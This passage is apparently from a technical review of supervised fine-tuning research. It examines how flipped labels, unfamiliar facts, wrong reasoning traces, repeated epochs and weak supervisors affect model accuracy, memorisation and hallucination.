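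Some of the scores do not fall steadily as noise increases. Llama-2 judged sentiment better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and it answered questions much worse at 30% than at 40%. Variation between runs may be the reason. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, three further runs of Llama-2, which differed only in their random seed, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last score is far below chance, so that model must have learned to reverse the labels or to print something that was neither label. Near the limit, the outcome can depend on the random seed, and most entries in the table rest on a single run. This also makes it hard to credit the paper's suggestion that typing errors can act as mild regularisation. The gains are mostly a point or two, and GPT-2's jump to 44.0 on questions did not recur at 30% typing errors, where it scored 34.9.

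The choice of which labels to flip also mattered. GPT-2 scored 82.3% when labels were flipped at random and 75.5% when the flipped examples were selected for their influence on the model. The main results report the 75.5% figure, so the other models' scores may also overstate the damage from random mistakes. This could explain part of the gap between Qwen2's score and the ideal case.

Inside the models, noise caused the largest changes in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task. Attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, changed only slightly. Noise altered the internal representations even for test items whose predicted answer stayed the same.

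These models are small and old (GPT-2 dates from 2019, Llama-2 from 2023 and Qwen2 from 2024). A recent model that already judges sentiment well may be harder to mislead, so the exact rates at which performance collapsed are a poor guide to current practice. Wrong targets should still do more harm than messy prompts, because the loss is computed only on the targets.

### True facts that the model did not know

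A correct training answer can still do harm if the base model had not already learned it. Gudibande and colleagues warned that such demonstrations may teach a model to guess.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first sorted the questions by whether the model already knew the answers. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

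They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on development questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model reproduced every training answer, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered test accuracy.

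The effect is easiest to see when all the training facts come from one category:

| How often the base model got the training facts right | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, best epoch | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only in sampled answers | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
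| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model missed almost half of the test questions that it had always got right before fine-tuning. Training worked best on facts the model got right some of the time, rather than those it knew perfectly, perhaps because this gave it practice in recalling shaky knowledge.

Across all the mixtures, a straight line described test accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

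$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\, f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\, f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_{\text{known}}$ and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model has already fitted. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. The coefficients had the same signs but were smaller for kinds of question that did not occur in training.

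When "I don't know" replaced the unknown answers in the training data, accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer fell with longer training. With a dataset in which half the answers were unknown, that accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary model, which answered every question. But the model trained with "I don't know" answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the whole test right, less than the ordinary model.

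Fine-tuning on obscure facts can leave a model less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when the obscure facts are not new to it. In one experiment in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) built two training sets with the same kinds of question and the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor). One set asked about popular subjects such as Chrysler, and the other about people and places that few readers look up. The test questions had different answers, so repeating the training answers would not help. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.5% after training on the popular subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The gap was widest on the less popular test questions, so the result cannot be explained by models doing best on whatever most resembles their training data.

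Their explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. When trained to give the occupation of someone it has stored little about, a model can lower its loss by ignoring the name and giving a typical occupation. They derived this for a one-layer transformer, where a fact's salience $S$ is the strength of the stored link from the subject to the answer. The model gets the fact wrong when its attention to the subject falls to $d/S$ or below, for some constant $d$. Training on facts with low salience moves attention from the subject to the words that mark the type of question. Weakly stored facts then fail first, because they need the most attention. In the Llama model, attention to the subject was also lower after training on obscure facts.

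Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar drop in attention to names in an experiment with invented people, which let them control exactly which facts Qwen2.5-1.5B had been trained on. They trained the model on some of the biographies in a further round of pretraining and kept others back for SFT. When every SFT question about one attribute, such as a person's university, concerned someone whose biography had been kept back, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on other attributes and on real facts.

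The mix of known and unknown facts within an attribute mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts. A few unknown facts did little harm among many known facts about the same attribute, but the same few did severe harm when they were the only examples for that attribute. Part of this difference may come from the lack of training on known facts, since the experiment removed those examples without replacing them.

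*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests three explanations for why learning about one person or place damages a model's knowledge of another. The model may learn a habit of guessing, it may run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts may interfere with stored facts about similar things. The paper first repeats the earlier experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts that were not in the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the training data contained only known facts.

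They then taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had name-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. Interference is the best of the three explanations, because a habit of guessing or a lack of capacity should have lowered the score with both kinds of name. Names that mixed real fragments with random ones had an effect in between. With 10,000 new facts, the drop grew from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the new names became more similar to real cities in the base model's internal representations.

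The mechanism resembles Ren and Sutherland's account of how one update spreads to other inputs. Let $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ be the model's internal representations of a new place and an old one, and let $u_y$ be the output direction for country $y$. One training step on the new place, whose country is $a$, changes the logit of $y$ for the old place by

$$\Delta z_y \approx \eta \, \langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \; \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

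where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first product is the push towards the new answer, and the second is the overlap between the two places. If Bergadena is in Greece and its representation lies close to Milan's, each step also moves Milan a little towards Greece. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a qualitative account, which predicts which facts suffer more but not by how much.

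When Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the model forgot just as much as in ordinary SFT. The forgetting therefore doesn't require any change to the attention weights, which fits poorly with the explanation that lower attention to names causes it. Both findings can still be true in a deep model, because altered feed-forward layers change the inputs to the attention layers above them. Lower attention to names may then be an effect of interference rather than its cause.

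Ordinary instruction data is less extreme than the data in these experiments, which all use short questions, often with half or more of the facts unknown. Kaplan and colleagues found that standard SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, left factual accuracy 2.6 points below the base model's, although it had been higher earlier in training. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 volunteer-written prompts and responses from Open Assistant. They split the responses into separate claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one when asked in several ways. It could recall 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge.

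After they removed the rest and trained on what remained, the share of correct claims in the model's biographies of real people rose from 36% to 56%. Much of that gain came from the model refusing more requests. It refused 252 of 500, up from 4, and made only half as many correct claims in total. A milder filter, which removed claims that the base model considered improbable, raised the share to 45% with 3 refusals, nearly the same number of correct claims, and about a third fewer false ones. This result is better evidence that unfamiliar claims in the training data cause false statements, because refusals cannot explain the gain.

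### Reasoning that ends in the wrong answer

Results for written reasoning look very different. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned base models on chain-of-thought (CoT) traces whose final answers were all wrong. The models often learned more from these traces than from correct solutions written by people.

The study compares human solutions with two sets of synthetic traces. To make the synthetic traces, Chandra and colleagues had a stronger model, usually Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempt each training problem 64 times. They sorted the attempts with an automatic check of the final answer and kept one correct and one wrong attempt per problem where both existed. They then trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B for ten epochs on each set.

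The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, Countdown and MBPP. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic. In MBPP, it has to write short Python programs, and the "wrong" demonstrations were programs that ran but failed at least one test. Scores are percentages, and the "untuned" column gives the higher of the base model's scores with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

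| Task | Model | Untuned | Human | Wrong synthetic | Correct synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
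| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |

On GSM8K, training on only 594 wrong traces raised Llama's accuracy from 39% to 59%. On MATH, wrong traces outperformed human solutions by only 2 to 4 points, but Qwen, which was already strong there, did best when trained on the human solutions. Correct traces outperformed wrong ones in every MBPP comparison, and by 16 to 20 points on Countdown, which has no human solutions.

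Each score is the highest that a run reached on the test set, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Chandra and colleagues also report averages, and in these Llama scores higher on MATH with human solutions (17%) than with wrong traces (15%), reversing the order of the peak scores. The result for Gemma-2-2B is more reliable. Over five random seeds, it averaged 16.2% on human solutions, 18.3% on wrong traces and 22.3% on correct ones, and the order was the same under most other batch sizes and learning rates. The larger Gemma-2-9B scored 30%, 32% and 34% respectively.

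Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. Text from a related model may be closer to what the student would write anyway, and so easier to learn from. A trace with a wrong answer may also still contain mostly valid steps.

To test closeness, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without changing the reasoning. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised MATH scores from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, the best result for the larger model. On MBPP, the gain was 5 to 18 points. The wording of a correct solution therefore clearly matters. It is less certain that closeness is the reason, because the paraphrases lowered the base model's perplexity (a measure of how unexpected it finds the text) only from 3.996 to 3.873. In the printed example, the paraphrase also ends with a "Final Answer" line, which the test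 prompt requires and the human solution lacks, so some of the gain on MATH may come from practice with that format.

To test the second explanation, they had the same 27B model write solutions that were nonsense throughout, with invented formulas. One solution, to a question about lemons per gallon, uses the square root of the number of lemons. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of these solutions and correct traces.

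| Training data | Accuracy on MATH | Training loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Correct synthetic traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary wrong traces | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% nonsense | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% nonsense | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% nonsense | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% nonsense | 8% | 0.59 |

The starting loss measures how improbable the demonstrations are under the model before fine-tuning. By that measure, nonsense is about as close to the model as correct traces are, but training on it gives 8% instead of 23%. Closeness may help explain why human solutions do badly, but it cannot explain the differences among the synthetic sets. It also doesn't explain the result for Gemma-2-2B's own wrong attempts. No text should be closer to the model, but training on them gave 15%, less than training on human solutions did.

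Ordinary wrong traces contain more correct reasoning than nonsense does. In one GSM8K problem, 24 kilos of sugar are divided equally among four bags, one of which tears and loses half its contents. The wrong trace correctly calculates that each bag held 6 kilos and that the torn one has 3 left. Its only error is in the last line, where it counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each intact bag, giving a total of 12 instead of 21. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong traces from each of two generating models and found only minor problems in 6 from one and 7 from the other. They also read ten traces with correct answers from each model, and 4 and 2 of these, respectively, had flawed reasoning. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that checking the final answer sorts traces only roughly by the quality of their reasoning.

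### Local and structural errors

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, measured how much the type of error matters. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 program-generated worked calculations, to which they added two types of error. A local error changes a digit or deletes a line after the calculation is finished, so the other lines remain correct. A structural error occurs during the calculation, and every later line builds on it.

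With local errors, the model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when every training example was noisy and 70% of the digits in the working were wrong. At 90% it learned nothing. If a wrong digit is equally likely to be any of the other nine, the right digit still appears 30% of the time at 70% noise, and each wrong one only about 8%. At 90% noise, all ten digits are equally common, so their frequencies no longer reveal the right one. Repetition also helps. Column addition has only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so 20,000 worked sums contain hundreds of noisy copies of each.

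When the demonstrations gave only the answer, without the working, accuracy on the same task fell linearly towards zero as the share of noisy examples rose to 100%. The model had to infer the carries itself and had far fewer examples of each rule to average over. Memorisation may also have contributed, since in the noise-free comparison Havrilla and Iyer trained for 100 epochs on answers alone but only ten on worked solutions.

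Structural errors did much more harm. Performance on addition, mixed arithmetic and finding a median collapsed once the chance of corrupting each new number exceeded 50%, and the median task became unreliable above 30%. These rates are not directly comparable with the share of wrong digits, and the corrupted calculations were sometimes much longer, which could itself hurt performance. Still, the difference makes sense, because the model can predict the next line from other correct lines after a local error, but the text after a structural error is consistent with the mistake.

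Missing steps did the most harm when the gaps varied between examples. Deleting 75% of the lines of working from every example cut accuracy on addition to about 60%, whereas deleting all of them left it at 91%. Examples that consistently showed no working were easier to learn from than examples that each showed a different fragment.

These results help explain why Qwen2 collapsed when trained on flipped sentiment labels, while training on wrong traces succeeded. In sentiment classification, a flipped label reverses the whole target. The sugar solution has one bad line after several good ones, and the mistakes in other traces differ from problem to problem, so they tend to cancel out while the valid steps add up. Nonsense solutions contain few valid steps. Countdown falls in between, because a wrong attempt may contain correct sums but doesn't demonstrate the skill of choosing a sequence that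 reaches the target.

Problem difficulty is another possible explanation of the *Shape of Thought* results, because a strong model produces wrong traces mainly for problems it finds hard, and hard problems might teach more. The comparisons on MATH and GSM8K cannot exclude this, since the sets cover different problems. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, however, because on MBPP the human and wrong programs were written for the same 354 problems, and all three models still scored higher when trained on the wrong ones. The margins for Gemma and Llama were only 8 and 6 of the 200 test problems, but Qwen's 17 points are too many to attribute to chance.

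Level of detail is harder to rule out as an explanation, because human solutions to mathematics problems often skip steps that a model would write out, and none of the comparisons controls for length or detail. If the extra detail is what helps, complete and correct solutions in the model's style should do even better, as the paraphrased solutions did for Gemma-2-9B.

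## When does repeated training become overfitting?

Repeated training often makes a model better at new problems while its held-out loss gets worse. O'Neill and colleagues saw a mild form of this.

Accuracy can improve while held-out loss gets worse, because most prompts have many acceptable responses and the loss depends only on the probability of the reference response. Suppose a model can begin a worked solution with opening A or B, which both lead to the right answer, or with C, which leads to a wrong one. Half of the held-out reference solutions begin with A and half with B.

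| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Held-out loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Many epochs later | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.77 | 99% |

By the end, the model has converged on A. It gets more answers right, but its loss more than doubles because it now assigns very low probability to half of the reference solutions. If it had converged on C, accuracy and loss would both have got worse.

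*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the validation loss of OpenAI's SFT models for InstructGPT got worse after one epoch, but that training for more epochs still improved both reward-model scores and people's ratings. OpenAI therefore chose its final SFT model by reward-model score.

### Repeating long reasoning traces

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked how best to divide a fixed number of updates between more traces and more passes through them. Each update used one trace, so 51,200 updates could be one pass through 51,200 traces, 32 passes through 1,600, or anything in between. The traces came from Olmo 3's SFT data and covered mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation. The tests were AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which contain 30 competition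 problems each, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

The table shows average accuracy on the three tests, with token accuracy in brackets. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in a sample of training responses that matched the model's most likely next token.

| Epochs | Traces | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
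| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Olmo 3 7B scored 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 traces and 17% after one pass through 51,200. Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by how well it worked for one pass through the full set, which if anything favoured the single pass. Olmo's held-out loss rose substantially with more passes, so by that measure the best-scoring models were badly overfitted.

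Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using token accuracy on the training data to decide when to stop, since the gains end at about the point where the model has memorised its training responses. This signal is approximate. Qwen3-4B did best at 96% token accuracy and had lost more than three points of test accuracy by 99.9%, so waiting for full memorisation would have meant training for too long. At 128 epochs it had lost more than half of its peak test accuracy, though it still beat the single pass. Because the training budget was fixed, the 128-epoch run used only 400 traces, and the lack of variety may have done as much harm as the repetition.

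Much of the improvement came from the models finishing their responses more often. They could write up to 30,000 tokens, and a response that hit this limit usually had no final answer to score. Across the three tests, Olmo finished 24% of its responses after one epoch and 89% after 32. On GPQA, the one-epoch model finished 31% of its responses and got 43% of those right. After 16 epochs, it finished 99% and got 41% of those right. Finishing more often therefore accounts for almost all of the rise in GPQA accuracy from 13% to 40%. The reasoning may also have improved, because the one-epoch model probably finished mostly on easier questions, while the 16-epoch model finished on nearly all of them.

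*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes the same failure in models that have had too little SFT on long traces. These models repeat intermediate claims and continue without making progress until they run out of tokens.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition fixes this by making the model more confident in reasoning patterns it already had, but they leave the cause as an open problem. More practice at stopping can't explain the improvement, because one pass through 51,200 traces contains exactly as many endings as 32 passes through 1,600.

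Repetition also beat fresh data when the traces came from a much weaker model. In a separate experiment, Olmo 3 7B learned from mathematics solutions by either a weak teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, or a stronger one, Qwen3-8B. With 6,400 updates, the best schedules reached 21.6% with the weak teacher and 26.1% with the strong one. Four times as many updates helped only with the strong teacher, where the best result rose to 35.5%, while the weak teacher's fell slightly to 20.8%.

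Kopiczko and colleagues then split the strong teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right, and trained on 400 traces of one kind for 16 epochs:

| Traces | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 29.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Right final answer | 23.4% | 37.3% | 34.2% |

The AIME differences are less than one problem out of 30, so only the GPQA gap is worth explaining. Kopiczko and colleagues point out that the wrong traces come from harder problems, which also complicates the experiments by Chandra and colleagues. The result also makes sense if the models were mainly learning to finish long chains of reasoning, since a trace with a wrong answer demonstrates that just as well.

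Good data is still worth keeping when training repeats examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base, each for 640 updates. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave better results than one pass through 20,000, but eight passes through all 20,000, in larger batches, gave the best results.

### When more examples beat more epochs

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports the opposite result on a very different task. Feng and Yang fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

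| Training pairs | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,830 | 40 | 0.033 | 0.770 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 15 | 0.123 | 0.403 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 88.7% |

A model that always gave both labels a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693. The model trained on 2,830 pairs has a higher loss than that, even though it is right 79% of the time, so it must be extremely confident in some of its wrong answers.

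The rows of the table involve very different amounts of training, so Feng and Yang also compared runs of about 15 minutes. Two passes through the full set reached 86.8%, and ten passes through a tenth of it reached 83.3%. This comparison still favours the full set, because the model trained on it got through twice as many pairs in the same time. In another run, the model trained on the smaller set made twenty passes, which matched the number of pairs in two passes through the full set, but it reached only about 83.9%. Its accuracy had stopped improving but had not fallen, so the extra repetition mainly wasted training time.

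Several differences between the tasks could explain why repetition helped in one and not in the other. Each Quora pair has only a yes-or-no label, and once the model predicts it confidently, the gradient is close to zero and another pass changes the model very little. A reasoning trace has thousands of tokens to predict, and after one epoch the models still got about a quarter of them wrong. The larger models had also probably learned much of the necessary mathematics and science in pretraining, while GPT-2 had to learn which changes of wording alter a question's meaning, which required many different pairs. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most.

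In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) varied how much each demonstration spelled out while keeping the task the same. They trained models on chains of up to 24 arithmetic operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. "Composed" demonstrations named every operation but skipped some intermediate results, while "implicit" demonstrations also left out some operations. Increasing training from one pass to 64 over the same 6,000 examples helped 3-billion-parameter models trained on composed demonstrations but hurt those trained on implicit ones. This is likely because a model cannot practise steps that the demonstration omits, so further passes mostly teach it to memorise results.

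The effect of repetition also seems to depend on whether the model already has the skill. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on worked multiplications of five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could almost never do beforehand. After the same number of updates, a model that had seen each solution once solved 66.3% of new problems, compared with 37.9% for a model that had seen a smaller set about eight times. On competition mathematics, where the base model already solved 95% of the test problems, the two schedules performed equally well. The multiplication examples were full worked solutions, so many tokens per example are not enough to make repetition as good as new data.

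Pretraining research suggests that the amount of other text between repeats may also matter. In *TRAIN SMARTER, NOT LONGER*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with web text. Mathematics accuracy peaked after about 30 passes when each pass included 0.05 billion tokens of web text, and after about 175 when each included 0.8 billion. The researchers estimate that such a model forgets a particular text after 1 to 5 billion tokens of further training, and they advise against repeating it sooner. This advice does not seem to apply to SFT on long traces, since repeating 1,600 reasoning traces helped even though each pass was at most 16 million tokens.

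### What steady accuracy can hide

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, looked for harm in models whose test accuracy had not fallen. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared it after three and ten epochs. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, but the perplexity of the reference solutions (the exponential of the average loss) was 4.5 times as high after ten epochs. They call this combination of stable accuracy and high perplexity over-memorisation.

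| Measure | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| The same, with a harmless sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six tests from other sources | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Variety of wording across responses (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Success in telling training examples from unseen ones (50 is guessing) | 58.5 | 72.2 |

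Ruan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the SFT gradient, which over many passes keeps one valid way of reaching the answer likely and makes the others very unlikely. This doesn't hurt performance if the model answers once, but it does if a developer samples several answers and keeps the best. With three or more samples per problem, the ten-epoch model solved fewer problems than the three-epoch model, and sampling at higher temperatures, which makes the output more random, did not eliminate the difference.

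The drops in accuracy are small and come from a single pair of checkpoints. Two of the six other tests account for most of the fall on those tests, and accuracy rose on one. The loss of variety is much better established, because it recurred with Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues also found that perplexity rose on GPQA while accuracy held steady, but accuracy settled at 22–25%, no better than guessing among four options. Their results on open-ended instructions are more informative. Between the second and tenth epochs, perplexity rose from 2.95 to 21.9 while the model's win rate with a GPT-4o judge rose from 7.6% to 10.8%.

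The last row of the table describes a privacy risk, because an outsider with access to the model can guess which examples were in the training set. The model may also reproduce those examples word for word. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. It prompted each model with 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and counted the example as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 20 tokens. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before held-out perplexity or task performance reached its best value, so stopping at the best held-out score may be too late to protect private data. Without countermeasures, Pythia 2.8B memorised 12% of the examples and Llama 3 70B memorised 26%.

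The usual warning sign that a model was about to memorise a passage was that, in the epoch before it could recite the passage, it reproduced an unusually large share of the passage's four- to six-token sequences. When Slack and Al Moubayed stopped training once this share averaged 20%, memorisation in Llama 3 70B fell to 12%, but the model's performance also fell by about 8%. They describe the loss of performance as minimal, but 8% is a lot to give up unless the data is sensitive.

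A model can recite a text without being able to use the facts in it. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with documents about invented events. This was continued pretraining rather than SFT on demonstrations. Models trained on structured fact sheets soon learned them almost perfectly but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. Models trained on news articles, blog posts and other varied accounts improved more. However, there were far fewer fact sheets, so the models saw each one more often, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Scores also rose on questions about events left out of training, so some of the gain came from learning how the documents and questions were written.

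Repetition can also cause damage that appears only after further training. In the main experiment, Sheikh trained LoRA adapters on the 9B model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, using three schedules with the same number of updates. Sheikh then trained each adapter further on everyday instructions with no mathematics, either for a full epoch at the original learning rate or for 20 updates at three times that rate.

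| Solutions in the mathematics training | Accuracy before further training | After one epoch of instructions | After 20 larger updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| New solutions to the same 579 problems on each pass | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The model that saw new solutions to the same 579 problems lost no accuracy, so the damage comes from repeating the same text, not from having few problems. Five updates of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, which suggests that training on instructions had suppressed the skill without erasing it. Merging the adapter into the model's weights and starting a new adapter prevented the loss during the full epoch of training on instructions, but not during the 20 larger updates.

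The effect had the same direction in every repeat on mathematics, including tests with two other models. In the 9B model, its size varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated solutions, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted how large it would be. All the reasoning training used LoRA, so the result may not hold for models that learned to reason through full fine-tuning.

### Copying a weaker supervisor's mistakes

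A model can overfit before it has seen any example twice. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study from OpenAI, trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The study measures success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

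The ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. The PGR is 50% if, for example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%.

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy peaked and then declined within the first epoch. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding the peak requires correct labels, which are assumed to be unavailable in this setting. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out data gained only about five points.

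A strong student model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can learn to predict the supervisor's errors, because those errors follow patterns. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) used a small neural network as the student and found that the outcome depended on the amount of data. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fitted every label and did about as well as its supervisor on new data. With 2,000 examples, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it did better early on but got worse as training continued.

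Theoretical papers disagree on how much stopping training early can help. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student model's error and calibration, and concludes that developers need a good, well-calibrated supervisor and should avoid training for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) presents a framework in which brief training on weak labels does not reliably approach the right answer even with unlimited data, because the pretrained model and the labels are both biased and combining them does not generally remove the bias.

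*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out the supervisor's wrong answers to mathematics problems can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, leaving the student weak on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the answers and the questions, and it recovered up to 100% of the performance gap for some models.

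### What to monitor during training

The number of epochs at which overfitting starts varies between training setups. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs, but Olmo 3 7B did better with 16 epochs on 3,200 long traces than with eight on 6,400. The best checkpoint also depends on the measure used to choose it. In one of Ruan and colleagues' LoRA runs, held-out perplexity was best at epoch 2 and held-out accuracy was best at epoch 9. The epoch 9 checkpoint scored 1.3 points higher than the epoch 2 checkpoint on tests resembling the training data, but 2.7 points lower on tests from other sources. Ruan and colleagues suggest choosing the most accurate checkpoint whose perplexity stays within a set range.

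A developer can track five things during a run:

- Held-out accuracy, scored on answers that the model writes itself. One test set should resemble the training data and another should differ from it. If the training labels come from a weaker model, even a small set of trusted labels is valuable, because agreement with the supervisor can keep rising while accuracy falls. If the model is due for another stage of training, it is worth repeating the test after a short trial of that stage.
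- Token accuracy on a fixed sample of training responses. For long reasoning traces, a value above about 95% suggests that further epochs will add little. For private data or unreliable labels, a high value is itself a warning.
- Diversity. The developer can sample ten responses to each problem and compare average accuracy with the share of problems solved at least once. If the average holds steady while the share falls, the model is losing alternative solutions.
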